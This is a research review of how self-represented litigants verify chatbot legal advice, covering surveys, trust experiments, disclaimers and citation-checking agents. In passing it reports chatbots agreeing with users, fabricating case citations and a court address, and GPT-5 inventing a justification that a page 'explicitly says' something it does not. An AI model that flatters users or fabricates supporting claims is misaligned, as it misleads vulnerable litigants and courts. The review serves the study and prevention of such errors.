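The most detailed study of how people check chatbot advice uses posts from Reddit, where people write under pseudonyms in forums on particular subjects. Owens and colleagues searched three legal forums and three AI forums for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. From more than 10,000 candidates, they kept 153 in which the writer described using AI on their own legal matter. In 77% of these, the writer had used it to draft something, such as a demand letter, a motion to dismiss or a settlement agreement.

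Only 17.3% of the accounts, about 27, mention any independent verification, defined generously to include comparing the answer with another chatbot's as well as consulting a legal source or a professional. Fifteen accounts (9.8%) describe comparing several chatbots. The remaining 12 or so (8% of the total) report only other kinds of checks, though some of the 15 may also have involved other checks.

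In 30 of the threads (19.6%), the writer asked the forum to comment on the chatbot's advice while there was still time to change what they did. Owens and colleagues measured this separately, so the two percentages can't be added.

Owens and colleagues treat 17.3% as a minimum for the share who checked, because others may have checked without saying so. A person writing about how they won back a deposit, for example, has little reason to mention ten minutes spent on a government website.

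A general survey suggests that people leave ordinary checks out of their Reddit posts. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,000 Americans who used a chatbot at least once a month. The most common ways of checking an answer included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. Comparing chatbots was among the least common, yet it appears in more than half of the Reddit posts that mention verification. Reddit's AI enthusiasts probably compare chatbots more than most people do, but they may also find these comparisons more interesting to write about than a web search.

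In the same survey, 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. That figure overstates how much people check, because it includes those who check very rarely. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always checked, and even that may be too high, since people like to describe themselves as careful. The survey wasn't specifically about law.

The two percentages could describe the same behaviour. If everyone checked one answer in six, everyone would truthfully say that they sometimes verify answers, but only about 17% of accounts of a single answer would include a check. A litigant needs to know whether the specific answer used in a court filing was checked.

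### Many sources, few checked citations

The British study seems at first to contradict the Reddit accounts. Only 6% of its chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for people who didn't use a chatbot. The 3.7 probably includes the chatbot, which would leave 2.7 other sources, still more than non-users consulted. Chatbot users may be more persistent, or may have had harder disputes.

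But consulting several sources about a problem is different from verifying a particular statement. Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, and a chatbot drafts her a letter that describes the rules on deposits correctly but cites a case that doesn't exist. She can consult several other sources about deposits without finding out that the case is fabricated.

| What she consults | What it can tell her | Whether it would expose the invented case |
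|---|---|---|
| Her sister | Whether the letter sounds reasonable | Almost certainly not |
| A government website | What the general rule is | No |
| An advice charity | How the rule applies to her | Only if the adviser looks up the case |
| A second chatbot | Whether another model gives a similar answer | Sometimes |
| A database of court decisions | Whether the case is there and what it decided | Usually |

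The website and the adviser would give her good reason to believe the rule. They might also make her more confident in the invented case, because everything else in the letter turned out to be right.

If a litigant speaks to an adviser on Monday and a chatbot drafts her letter on Friday, she has used two sources, but the adviser has never seen the letter. An adviser who does see it may not have time to look up the citations. JUSTICE mentions anecdotal reports that advice organisations are struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents people bring them.

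The British and Reddit findings are compatible, because people with legal problems may seek a lot of help and still file a citation that nobody has looked up. The British study's published results don't cover individual citations, and most of its participants probably had none to check.

### Asking another chatbot, or a forum

One Reddit user described making chatbots "argue with each other" to expose mistakes and omissions. This can work. If one chatbot gives a tenant's deadline to respond as 14 days and another gives it as 30, at least one is wrong, and the tenant knows to look up the deadline.

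Agreement between chatbots is less informative because developers train different models on much of the same text, so the models can share the same gaps and errors. A question such as "is this case about deposits real?" also gives the second chatbot a plausible name and subject to use in its answer. Unless it searches for the case, it answers from the same kind of statistical pattern that produced the invented citation.

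To illustrate the problem roughly, suppose a second chatbot confirms 95% of real cases and 40% of fabricated ones (both made-up rates). It checks 1,000 citations, of which 66 are fabricated, about the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1.

| | Real cases (934) | Invented cases (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Second chatbot says it is real | 887 | 26 |
| Second chatbot says it is not real | 47 | 40 |

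The check catches 40 of the 66 invented cases, which makes it well worth doing. But the other 26 pass and then appear to be independently confirmed. More than half of the cases the chatbot flags are real, so a user who deleted every flagged case would lose 47 good authorities. The user would have to look up the flagged cases anyway to find out which are real.

Reading the court's decision avoids this because its text doesn't depend on what any model has learned. A second chatbot with web search is most useful when it links to the decision and the user opens the link.

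Forums have a different weakness, which is that only about 5% of the replies came from legal forums, where people were more likely to discuss the substance. It was the main content of about 66% of replies there, compared with 11% in the AI forums. The legal forums also had 26 sceptical replies and 4 supportive ones, while supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones in the AI forums. (An AI model sorted the replies, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral researchers in law.) A litigant who wants to find mistakes would probably do better to post in a legal forum, because replies in an AI forum are more likely to be encouraging.

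Even a knowledgeable stranger may comment on an argument without looking up its citations. Owens and colleagues don't report how often replies exposed false citations.

### Reassurance and a lawyer's tone

People also turn to chatbots because they are frightened. In the British chats, one person facing dismissal felt "a little lost and powerless", and another asked the chatbot to talk them through a court hearing because they were "scared about the process". Of the 153 Reddit accounts, 18 (11.8%) describe some form of emotional support. People dealing with domestic violence, for example, used AI to write calm messages that might later serve as evidence.

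Support of this kind can be valuable even when the legal advice is poor. When one Reddit user was facing eviction, ChatGPT wrongly counted their caregiver grants as income, an error that could have damaged their case. But it also gave them good advice, reminding them in every later session to contact a law firm that works for free.

Users risk confusing comfort with agreement. One participant in the British study described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view. A "yes" would be weak evidence that the view was right, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. JUSTICE is concerned that people who seek emotional and legal help in the same conversation may get less reliable advice. Researchers have tested this possibility in controlled experiments.

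Owens and colleagues go further and argue that most users act on the advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. This is plausible, but they have less evidence for it than for their findings on checking. If a user doesn't mention verifying the advice, we can't tell what persuaded them, or whether anything did. Someone with a deadline may send a draft they don't fully believe. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether reassurance makes people check less.

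They offer better evidence of how a lawyer-like tone affects the recipient. Several users wrote that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. These users valued the tone for what it could get them, and might have valued it even if they didn't believe every sentence.

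### Caution in surveys, confidence in court

Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) quotes Jennifer Leitch, director of the Canadian litigants' project, as saying that early survey responses showed general caution about tools like ChatGPT because of their reputation for inaccuracy. Many of the AI users in the project's later report were also unsure how reliable the tools were. One gave a fairly well-calibrated judgement, finding AI very helpful for letters but writing that it had missed the strongest points of their case.

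Several Canadian courts told *Canadian Lawyer* that litigants who use AI are filing more material and are more convinced that they are right (*GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*). This evidence is anecdotal, and people who sue have always tended to believe in their case.

Both impressions could be accurate. Judges see the people who decided to file, and the users with the most doubts may have given up earlier. A person can also think chatbots often make mistakes and still believe a particular answer, especially one that confirms what they already thought. Survey questions are mostly about chatbots in general, but a litigant has to judge one answer at a time. In the American survey, 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, but nobody tested whether they could.

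More experience with AI doesn't necessarily improve that judgement. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a study for the regulator that oversees legal services in England and Wales, found that people with experience of AI tended to be more optimistic about its benefits. Regular users were also less likely to want mandatory regulation. They may have learned that the tools are good, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 488 Germans about AI in law, cites earlier research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks.

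The public also wants more protection than it has. The Legal Services Board (2026), the regulator that commissioned Keating and Gosling's study, reports that people consider a minimum guarantee of accuracy non-negotiable, but that almost no standards exist specifically for consumer legal AI. Anyone who assumes that such a guarantee already exists will probably trust a chatbot too much, but the published findings don't show how many people make that assumption.

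### What a good result teaches

Reddit users mostly report that AI helped them. Owens and colleagues write that, among reports with a clear result, favourable ones outnumber unfavourable ones by roughly 20 to 1. Their breakdown by type of opponent implies a smaller ratio, about 53 to 5. Neither ratio can be read as a success rate, because people are more likely to post about a win than a loss, some posts may be disguised advertising, and nobody verified the results.

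In these accounts, half of the 18 people whose opponent was an individual without a lawyer reported a good result, compared with about a quarter of the 31 whose individual opponent had one. Lawyers are better able to see that a threatening letter has no legal basis, which may partly explain the difference. But people also hire lawyers for more serious disputes, which are harder to win with or without a chatbot, and the numbers are small.

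False legal information appears in 13.1% of the accounts, and those accounts report fewer good results and more bad ones than accounts of other risks. Not all the mistakes were about case law. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after relying on a court address the chatbot had made up.

Users can also come to trust a chatbot's citations because its letters get results. A landlord who returns a deposit may have read the law and accepted it, or may just want to avoid an argument. Either way, the tenant sees that the letter worked. After three such letters, she has good evidence that the chatbot writes effective letters but very little that its citations are real, because it's possible that no recipient looked them up. If she then uses it to write a court filing, her opponent's lawyer probably will check the citations.

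## Experiments on lay trust in chatbot legal advice

Surveys measure how much people say they trust a chatbot, but the researchers rarely know whether the chatbot was right. In an experiment, researchers can show people a mix of answers known to be correct or wrong and see which ones they accept. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents. Two experiments used legal advice but measured other things, and the best tests so far of whether people's trust matches a chatbot's accuracy used trivia and physics questions.

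### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) asked whether lay people were more willing to act on advice from ChatGPT-4o or from a lawyer. They wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on posts in a British legal advice forum. In one, a landlord threatens to evict a tenant for keeping a dog that the landlord had agreed to. ChatGPT-4o answered all 18, and three UK lawyers answered the ones in their own fields.

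In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK each read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. They rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. The researchers told only half of them which answers came from ChatGPT and which from lawyers. A second experiment repeated the version in which participants weren't told.

| Average rating out of 9 | People | ChatGPT-4o | Lawyers |
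|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice in both experiments when the source was hidden. The gap was statistically significant but small, at half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference, mainly because the lawyers got higher ratings. All six averages are around 7, so people said they were fairly willing to act on a single paragraph of legal advice whoever wrote it, though they risked nothing by saying so.

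A third experiment tested whether 110 other people could tell the two sources apart. Their average score was 0.59, which means that, given one text by a lawyer and one by ChatGPT, they would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be written by a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It isn't clear why people preferred ChatGPT's answers. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words, compared with 170) but harder to read according to a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken difficult language for good advice, but they didn't test this.

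More importantly, the researchers neither varied nor checked the accuracy of the advice. The study therefore shows which advice participants preferred, but not whether that advice was better. At least one of ChatGPT's answers looks doubtful. A user wrote that his father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", and ChatGPT explained the offence as if a law of that name existed. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about something other than what ChatGPT described. If the lawyer was right, participants who preferred ChatGPT's answer chose one that addressed the wrong charge.

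### Warnings before a legal chat

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, came closer to ordinary use by having people talk to a live chatbot. More than 900 participants were in five groups. One group saw no message, three saw warnings of different strengths (weak, medium or strong), and the fifth saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, modelled on OpenAI's statements. Everyone then read a legal scenario, said what they would do, asked the chatbot for advice and answered questions about that advice.

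Neither the warnings nor the marketing claim changed trust by a statistically significant amount. Stronger warnings had a modest effect that could have been due to chance.

However, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Five equal groups would have had about 180 people each. If half the people without a warning relied on the advice, a comparison of that size would reliably detect a drop of about 15 percentage points, but not a drop of five points. Many participants had probably also seen similar warnings before, because the thesis's warnings copied the style of those on popular chatbots. In the same survey, 21% said they had already used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those had found it credible and acted on it.

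No later published version of the thesis seems to exist, so its null result is best read as a sign that ordinary warnings don't have a large effect. Even a clear drop in trust would have been hard to interpret, because a warning that makes people doubt good advice as much as bad advice may not help them.

### Right and wrong answers at random

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did control the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three.

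Some participants got answers from a neutral chatbot, and the rest got the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web, ask the chatbot more questions or use another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

The regression results imply roughly the following rates of agreement for a typical participant on a typical question.

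| Chatbot's style | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 35% |
| Warm | 85% | 53% |

These percentages have wide margins of error, but they include both of the rates needed to measure appropriate reliance. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree. They still accepted a third to a half of the wrong answers, even though there was a search button on the same page.

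Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement with the chatbot, both when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance. The simpler reading is that a friendly chatbot gets more agreement whether or not it is right. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

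This experiment bears on the worry that people who seek comfort and legal help in the same chat end up worse off, but a cheerful answer about South American plants is only a mild version of that situation. A frightened tenant may respond more strongly to a chatbot that seems to be on her side, and the experiment doesn't test that.

The results on checking are clearer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. There was no detectable difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers. They seem to have checked from habit rather than because they sensed that an answer was false. They also checked more than Owens and colleagues found in Reddit accounts of legal problems, probably because the participants had a search button in front of them and knew that the extension was recording their browsing.

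In the browsing records, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.01) between trust and checking in a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users. But that survey measured each with a single question and relied on self-reports, mostly from students. The browsing records are better evidence, at least for people willing to install a tracking extension, though many others dropped out when they learned they would have to install one.

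Opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers. The study's design may explain this, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer, so a quick search often turned up the same mistake. A search for an invented court case finds either nothing or a different case, so checking whether a case exists should work better than checking did in this study. Checking what a real case decided is more like checking the trivia answers, because plenty of plausible text on the right subject could mislead a hurried reader.

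Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual. Perhaps people who use several AI tools are better at this kind of task, in which case telling a litigant to ask a second chatbot may not give the same benefit.

### Learning from mistakes

A litigant who uses a chatbot for months might learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants answered hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants found out the correct answer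 after each conversation, while others never did.

| Chatbot's record | Persuaded people who got feedback | Persuaded people who got none |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to discount a chatbot that was wrong every time if they were given feedback. Without feedback, they followed it at least as often as one that had been right every time. Trust tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, although the human advisers were other participants, not experts.

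Litigants get very little feedback of this kind. A ruling may come months after the filing and may not mention the citations. But unlike the participants, who had to answer without looking anything up, litigants can check in a minute or two whether a case is in a free database. Those who check citations as they go in effect give themselves the feedback that worked in the experiment.

Checking citations would teach users more slowly than the experiment did, because the experiment used chatbots that were very easy to tell apart. If a chatbot invents 6.57% of its citations, as GPT-5.1 did in drafting tests, a user who looks up five has a 71% chance of finding that all five exist.

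### A warning on the page and a mark on the citation

According to Schneiders and colleagues, ChatGPT's disclaimer in August 2024 was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The same disclaimer appears under correct and incorrect answers, so it can't help users tell them apart. A litigant who takes it seriously has to either check every answer or be slightly distrustful of them all.

Becoming slightly more suspicious of every citation is a poor strategy for a user who can't tell real ones from invented ones. Suppose a draft has 15 citations, one of them invented, and a warning leads such a user to keep 80% of them instead of 90%. On average, the user deletes 1.4 more real citations and 0.1 more invented ones, or 14 real citations for each invented one. The warning helps only if it makes the user look citations up, and a user who has time to check three at random has a 20% chance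 of finding the invented one.

Suppose a program marks particular citations as doubtful, including 80% of invented cases and 10% of real ones (both rates are hypothetical). It would mark about two of the 15 on average. Looking up only those would expose the invented case 80% of the time, with less work than three random lookups.

Research outside law gives this idea some support. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with false AI answers and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw ChatGPT's usual warning followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. Telling people where an AI system tends to fail was more promising, and in a study covering three kinds of task it helped them catch errors and rely on the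 system more appropriately.

However, *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, cites controlled trials in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen was effective. Marking uncertain words made people accept fewer wrong answers, but they often took longer and their choices did not reliably improve overall. This is probably the work by Bo and colleagues that Blanchard and colleagues also list, which used problems from the American law school admission test. Those problems test reasoning and require no knowledge of law. Doubt about a legal citation is easier to act on because people can look up the case in a database, which they cannot do for the answers to those problems.

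A disclaimer can even backfire. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice and information with disclaimers in different positions, and some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But these ratings are a poor measure, since they averaged 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for one in bold type.

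Citations make people trust an answer more, which is another reason to put the warning on the citation itself. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were chosen at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so some may already have been suspicious. For a litigant, a well-formatted false citation may be worse than none, because it makes the argument around it more convincing.

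In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent. The researchers propose detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them. A legal version of such a tool could flag a citation whose volume and page number belong to a case with another name, a contradiction that a lay person can understand without reading the case.

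No trial seems to have marked individual legal citations and recorded whether lay people looked them up, removed them or filed them anyway. Such a trial would also have to examine what people do with unmarked citations. In the example above, the program misses one invented case in five, and a user who takes the absence of a mark as approval will file a missed case with more confidence than they would have without the program. Marking only cases that do not exist would also miss real cases that the chatbot had misdescribed.

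### A test with real and invented citations

Two projects come close to testing calibration in law. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks whether users trust an AI too much or too little, and one of its three scenarios is legal. People without expertise completed 18 steps in the legal scenario. The system classed 12 steps as too little trust, four as too much and two as well calibrated. But it starts every session in the "too little" category by design, and 18 steps are very few, so the result doesn't show that lay people are too sceptical of legal AI. REGALS's *Responsible Employment of Generative AI for Legal Services*, a UK project, plans to assess whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound and to run experiments on how far lay people rely on it. A test of calibration needs both, and the people in the experiments must see the same advice that the experts have assessed.

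An adequate experiment could give each participant the papers in a mock eviction case and a chatbot's draft of the tenant's answer. Suppose the draft has 12 citations, and lawyers have confirmed that nine are sound, two are invented, and one is a real case that doesn't support the argument. Participants have 90 minutes and free access to a database of court decisions, and they can edit the draft before submitting it. The researchers record every search.

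Each participant also estimates how likely each citation is to be sound. These estimates distinguish behaviours that look identical in a court record. Someone who leaves in an invented case after giving it a 95% chance of being sound has trusted it too much, while someone who leaves it in at 40% has relied on it without much trust and needs a different kind of help. Asking for the estimates could make people suspicious, so half of the participants should be asked only after they have submitted the draft.

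Experiments should use drafts with different error rates. Participants who believe 80% of the citations in a draft where 75% are sound look well calibrated, but they might believe 80% of the citations in any draft. Some participants should therefore get a draft with one bad citation and others a draft with five. If average trust is the same in both groups, participants are not responding to the quality of the draft.

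Participants need enough at stake to make checking worthwhile. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence a question, and 10 pence pays for 29 seconds at that hourly rate. If checking a legal citation takes four minutes, checking 12 takes 48 minutes, which is worth £10 at the same rate. A £40 bonus for submitting a draft without invented cases would give participants a reason to check, though a much weaker one than the prospect of losing a home.

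Once this basic version works, the researchers could compare drafts that have no warning, a general warning or marks on doubtful citations. They would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who remove a particular invented case. They should also count the sound citations that people remove, because a warning that scared people into deleting every citation would otherwise look like a success.

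Planting false citations in real litigants' papers would be wrong, so a law library or legal aid office could instead study the drafts that litigants bring in. Staff could ask how confident a litigant is in each citation, watch how the litigant checks it, and then look it up themselves and point out any errors so the litigant can correct them before filing. The researchers could not control which citations were false, but they would learn how people judge a chatbot's work when their own case depends on it.

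## Proposed remedies: citation checkers, free case law, court-run assistants and liability for chatbot makers

Courts' existing rules mostly punish litigants who file false citations and do little to make citations easier to check. The main proposed remedies are citation-checking software, free access to court decisions, assistants run by courts or legal aid offices, and liability for the companies that make chatbots. Each should be judged by whether it makes checking easier for the litigant, moves the work to someone better placed to do it, or only adds another punishment.

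### How a citation checker works

Liu and colleagues built a checker around an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as a database search, and uses the result to choose the next one. The agent first lists every citation, quotation and claimed holding in a passage and marks each as pending. It can then look up a citation on CourtListener, open an opinion, search its text, read selected lines, or search the web. It updates the list after each action and has at most 30 steps to finish.

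One test passage cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision from South Carolina, by its Westlaw number. CourtListener returned nothing for that number, so a simple lookup tool would have reported the citation as fake. The agent instead searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number, and correctly concluded that the citation was real.

Looking for a second document that cites a case is sensible, but finding one doesn't prove that the case exists. Westlaw and Lexis once loaded one of ChatGPT's invented opinions from *Mata v. Avianca*, so fake cases can leave traces too. This check will become less reliable as more false citations get into public filings.

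### What the scores mean

The researchers tested the agent on LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 of these from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements that language models wrote about what a real case decided, and only 42 of those were correct. The scores come from 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

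Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors, and a checker flags 12 passages, eight of them rightly. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/12, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 73%. A checker can't get a high F1 score by flagging everything, because its precision would collapse.

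The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 in the researchers' agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall, non-existent cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched case names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, altered quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
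| Recall, misstated holdings | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, wrong page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |

For every 100 errors in the test, the GPT-5 agent found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, so about three in five of its alarms were false. Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. These figures assume that the researchers pooled all the excerpts rather than averaging a separate score for each. GPT-5's precision and recall give exactly its published F1 score when put into the formula, which suggests that the scores were pooled.

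A lay user would probably see an even worse ratio, because the benchmark is full of errors. About a quarter of its citations contain one, compared with the 6.57% of invented cases in GPT-5.1's drafts. Suppose a draft has 15 citations, one of them bad, and the agents raise false alarms about sound citations as often as they did in the test. The GPT-5 agent would probably find the bad one, but would also raise five or six false alarms. Claude Code would raise about one, but would miss the bad citation more than a third of the time. (This is rough, since an alarm can concern a quotation or a holding as well as a citation.)

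Six flagged citations in a 15-citation draft are a nuisance for a lawyer with Westlaw, who can check each one quickly. A tenant might have to visit a law library to check them, or delete all six passages even though five are sound. After a few false alarms, she may stop taking the warnings seriously. For most lay users, Claude Code's results look more useful, even though it misses more.

The perfect score on non-existent cases should be treated with some caution, because the researchers made those citations by inventing reporter series, such as the one in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A chatbot is more likely to combine the name of a real series with plausible numbers, or to make up a Westlaw number. The benchmark has no invented Westlaw numbers, which may be the hardest fakes for a free tool to detect.

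The score on misstated holdings may also be inflated. About 60% of those errors come from the set of 300 model-written statements, 86% of which are wrong. A checker that flagged every statement in that set would catch all of its errors and be mistaken only 14% of the time.

Long briefs are another problem. The typical excerpt had only two citations, yet GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and ran out of steps in 29.5% of them. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would take about 230 steps. The obstacle is more cost than ability, and stronger models have come out since, so checkers will probably improve. Still, a free service that checked every draft this way would cost much more to run than one that only looks up whether cases exist.

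### Whether the case supports the claim

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor page-number scores largely to missing information, since 19.9% of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A different experiment suggests that better access would solve only part of the problem.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if a given text supported a passage from a real court opinion or brief that cited it. The models received each passage with either the correct text, text from another case, or the wrong page of the correct case. None of the material was behind a paywall.

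They caught 93–100% of unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. In one example, a passage quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the page the model received was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation, although the page does not. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined included a similar invented justification. A lay user who asks why a citation is sound could easily find such an answer convincing.

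The result matters for more than page numbers, because judging whether a real decision supports an argument takes the same skill. The models seem to have accepted text that was on roughly the right subject. Some of their apparent errors may not be errors, since three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the test's labels 84–88% of the time.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of the errors. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page as support for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A lay reader can do the same check by opening the opinion and searching for the words.

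Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to confirm that quoted words appeared. The models caught more errors but raised more false alarms. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, but its false alarms on sound citations rose from 12% to 36%. Verma concludes that the instructions made models more likely to flag citations in general, rather than better at telling good citations from bad. That is fair for most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception. On briefs, it caught 77%, up from 54%, and its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

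Another approach is to have a checker report its confidence. Demir tested "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When none of the holdings offered was correct, the most cautious decision model, Jev, still picked one 30.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best ordinary model. Jev also selected none in 26.2% of the cases where a correct holding was available, while the ordinary models did so in fewer than 8%.

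Combining the two kinds of model works better. Demir found that accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations. Decision models are cheap enough for a free chatbot to run one on every citation. One matched the best ordinary model on the standard version of the test at about a fifty-fifth of the cost. But in this scheme a person reviews the cases where the models disagree. A self-represented litigant, unlike a law firm, has no one else to do this and may well not know how.

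### Free case law

The free databases have the same gaps for software as for people. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from the appeal briefs they collected, and CourtListener's lookup failed for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these cited cases by Westlaw or Lexis number. Lawyers wrote the briefs years before ChatGPT, so nearly all of the missing citations must be real.

If 66 of 1,000 citations in chatbot drafts are invented, and the database lacks 10% of the real cases cited, lookups will fail for 159 citations, of which 66 are invented and 93 are real. A litigant who deleted every citation she couldn't find would therefore delete more real authorities than invented ones. With a complete database, lookups would fail only for the invented cases.

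Some real citations fail the lookup only because CourtListener has the opinion but not its Westlaw number. A search for the parties' names can still find these opinions. Claude Code often searched this way, and flagged as fake only 10.9% of the real citations that had failed the lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, apparently because it treated "not found" as proof of a fake. Litigants can also search by name, but they may need to be told to do so.

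Other gaps are harder to get around. The federal courts' document system, PACER, charges by the page. CourtListener doesn't show whether a later court has overturned a decision, so someone who carefully checks every citation can still rely on a case that is no longer good law.

Liu and colleagues want courts to provide free access to all reported decisions in an official format. This would make checking cheaper for litigants, their opponents, judges' clerks and the people who build free checkers. It also seems right regardless of AI, since people have to obey the law whether or not they can pay to read it. Access for software needs separate attention, though. Canada's CanLII is free for people to search but doesn't allow automated agents, so a free Canadian checker can't use the best source available.

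But being able to check citations cheaply helps only people who check them, as Macintosh Zheng's count of Canadian rulings suggests. Free case law would probably help most if a tool looked up citations automatically, so that litigants didn't have to suspect them first.

### Screening by courts, and assistants they could run

Courts could build an automatic lookup into their own filing systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen papers for citation problems at or before filing, and point to a tool from Stanford and Los Angeles County that checks requests for default judgments for defects. Screening would take work off opponents, who now pay lawyers to search for cases that don't exist. It would also give litigants prompt feedback on particular citations, which they rarely get now.

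Courts are better placed than tenants to use an imperfect citation checker, because a clerk with a Westlaw subscription can clear a false alarm in a minute or two. Given the error rates above, however, automatic rejection would block many sound filings, and a tenant whose answer is rejected on the last day may lose her home by default. It would be safer for the court to accept the filing, send the litigant a list of doubtful citations, and allow a few days for corrections.

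Courts and legal aid offices could also offer their own assistants. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes work with both on pilots for eviction defence, debt and the legal problems of people leaving prison. Many of these tools are meant to help legal professionals serve more people. Someone with legal training then checks the output, but the number of people who get help still depends on the number of staff.

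The lab has also asked legal aid lawyers, hotline staff and court employees to rate AI answers to ordinary people's questions, and has watched members of the public use AI on a fictional legal problem. The lab's overview doesn't include accuracy figures for the pilots or the outcomes of users' cases, so it doesn't show whether the assistants do better than a general chatbot.

Court-run assistants could plausibly avoid some of the problems of general chatbots. An assistant for one eviction court has to cover only a few forms, deadlines and local rules, and staff can check that material in advance. It can ask every tenant the same necessary questions, which general chatbots failed to do, according to lawyers who tested them. Most importantly, it can help a tenant fill in a standard form that needs no case citations, which removes both the risk of fabricated citations and the need to check for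 them.

A court-run assistant offers a narrower service because the court has to stay neutral between landlord and tenant. It can explain how to raise a defence but can't really argue that the tenant's defence is a good one. People who want that would still go to ChatGPT, or to a legal aid office if it will take them.

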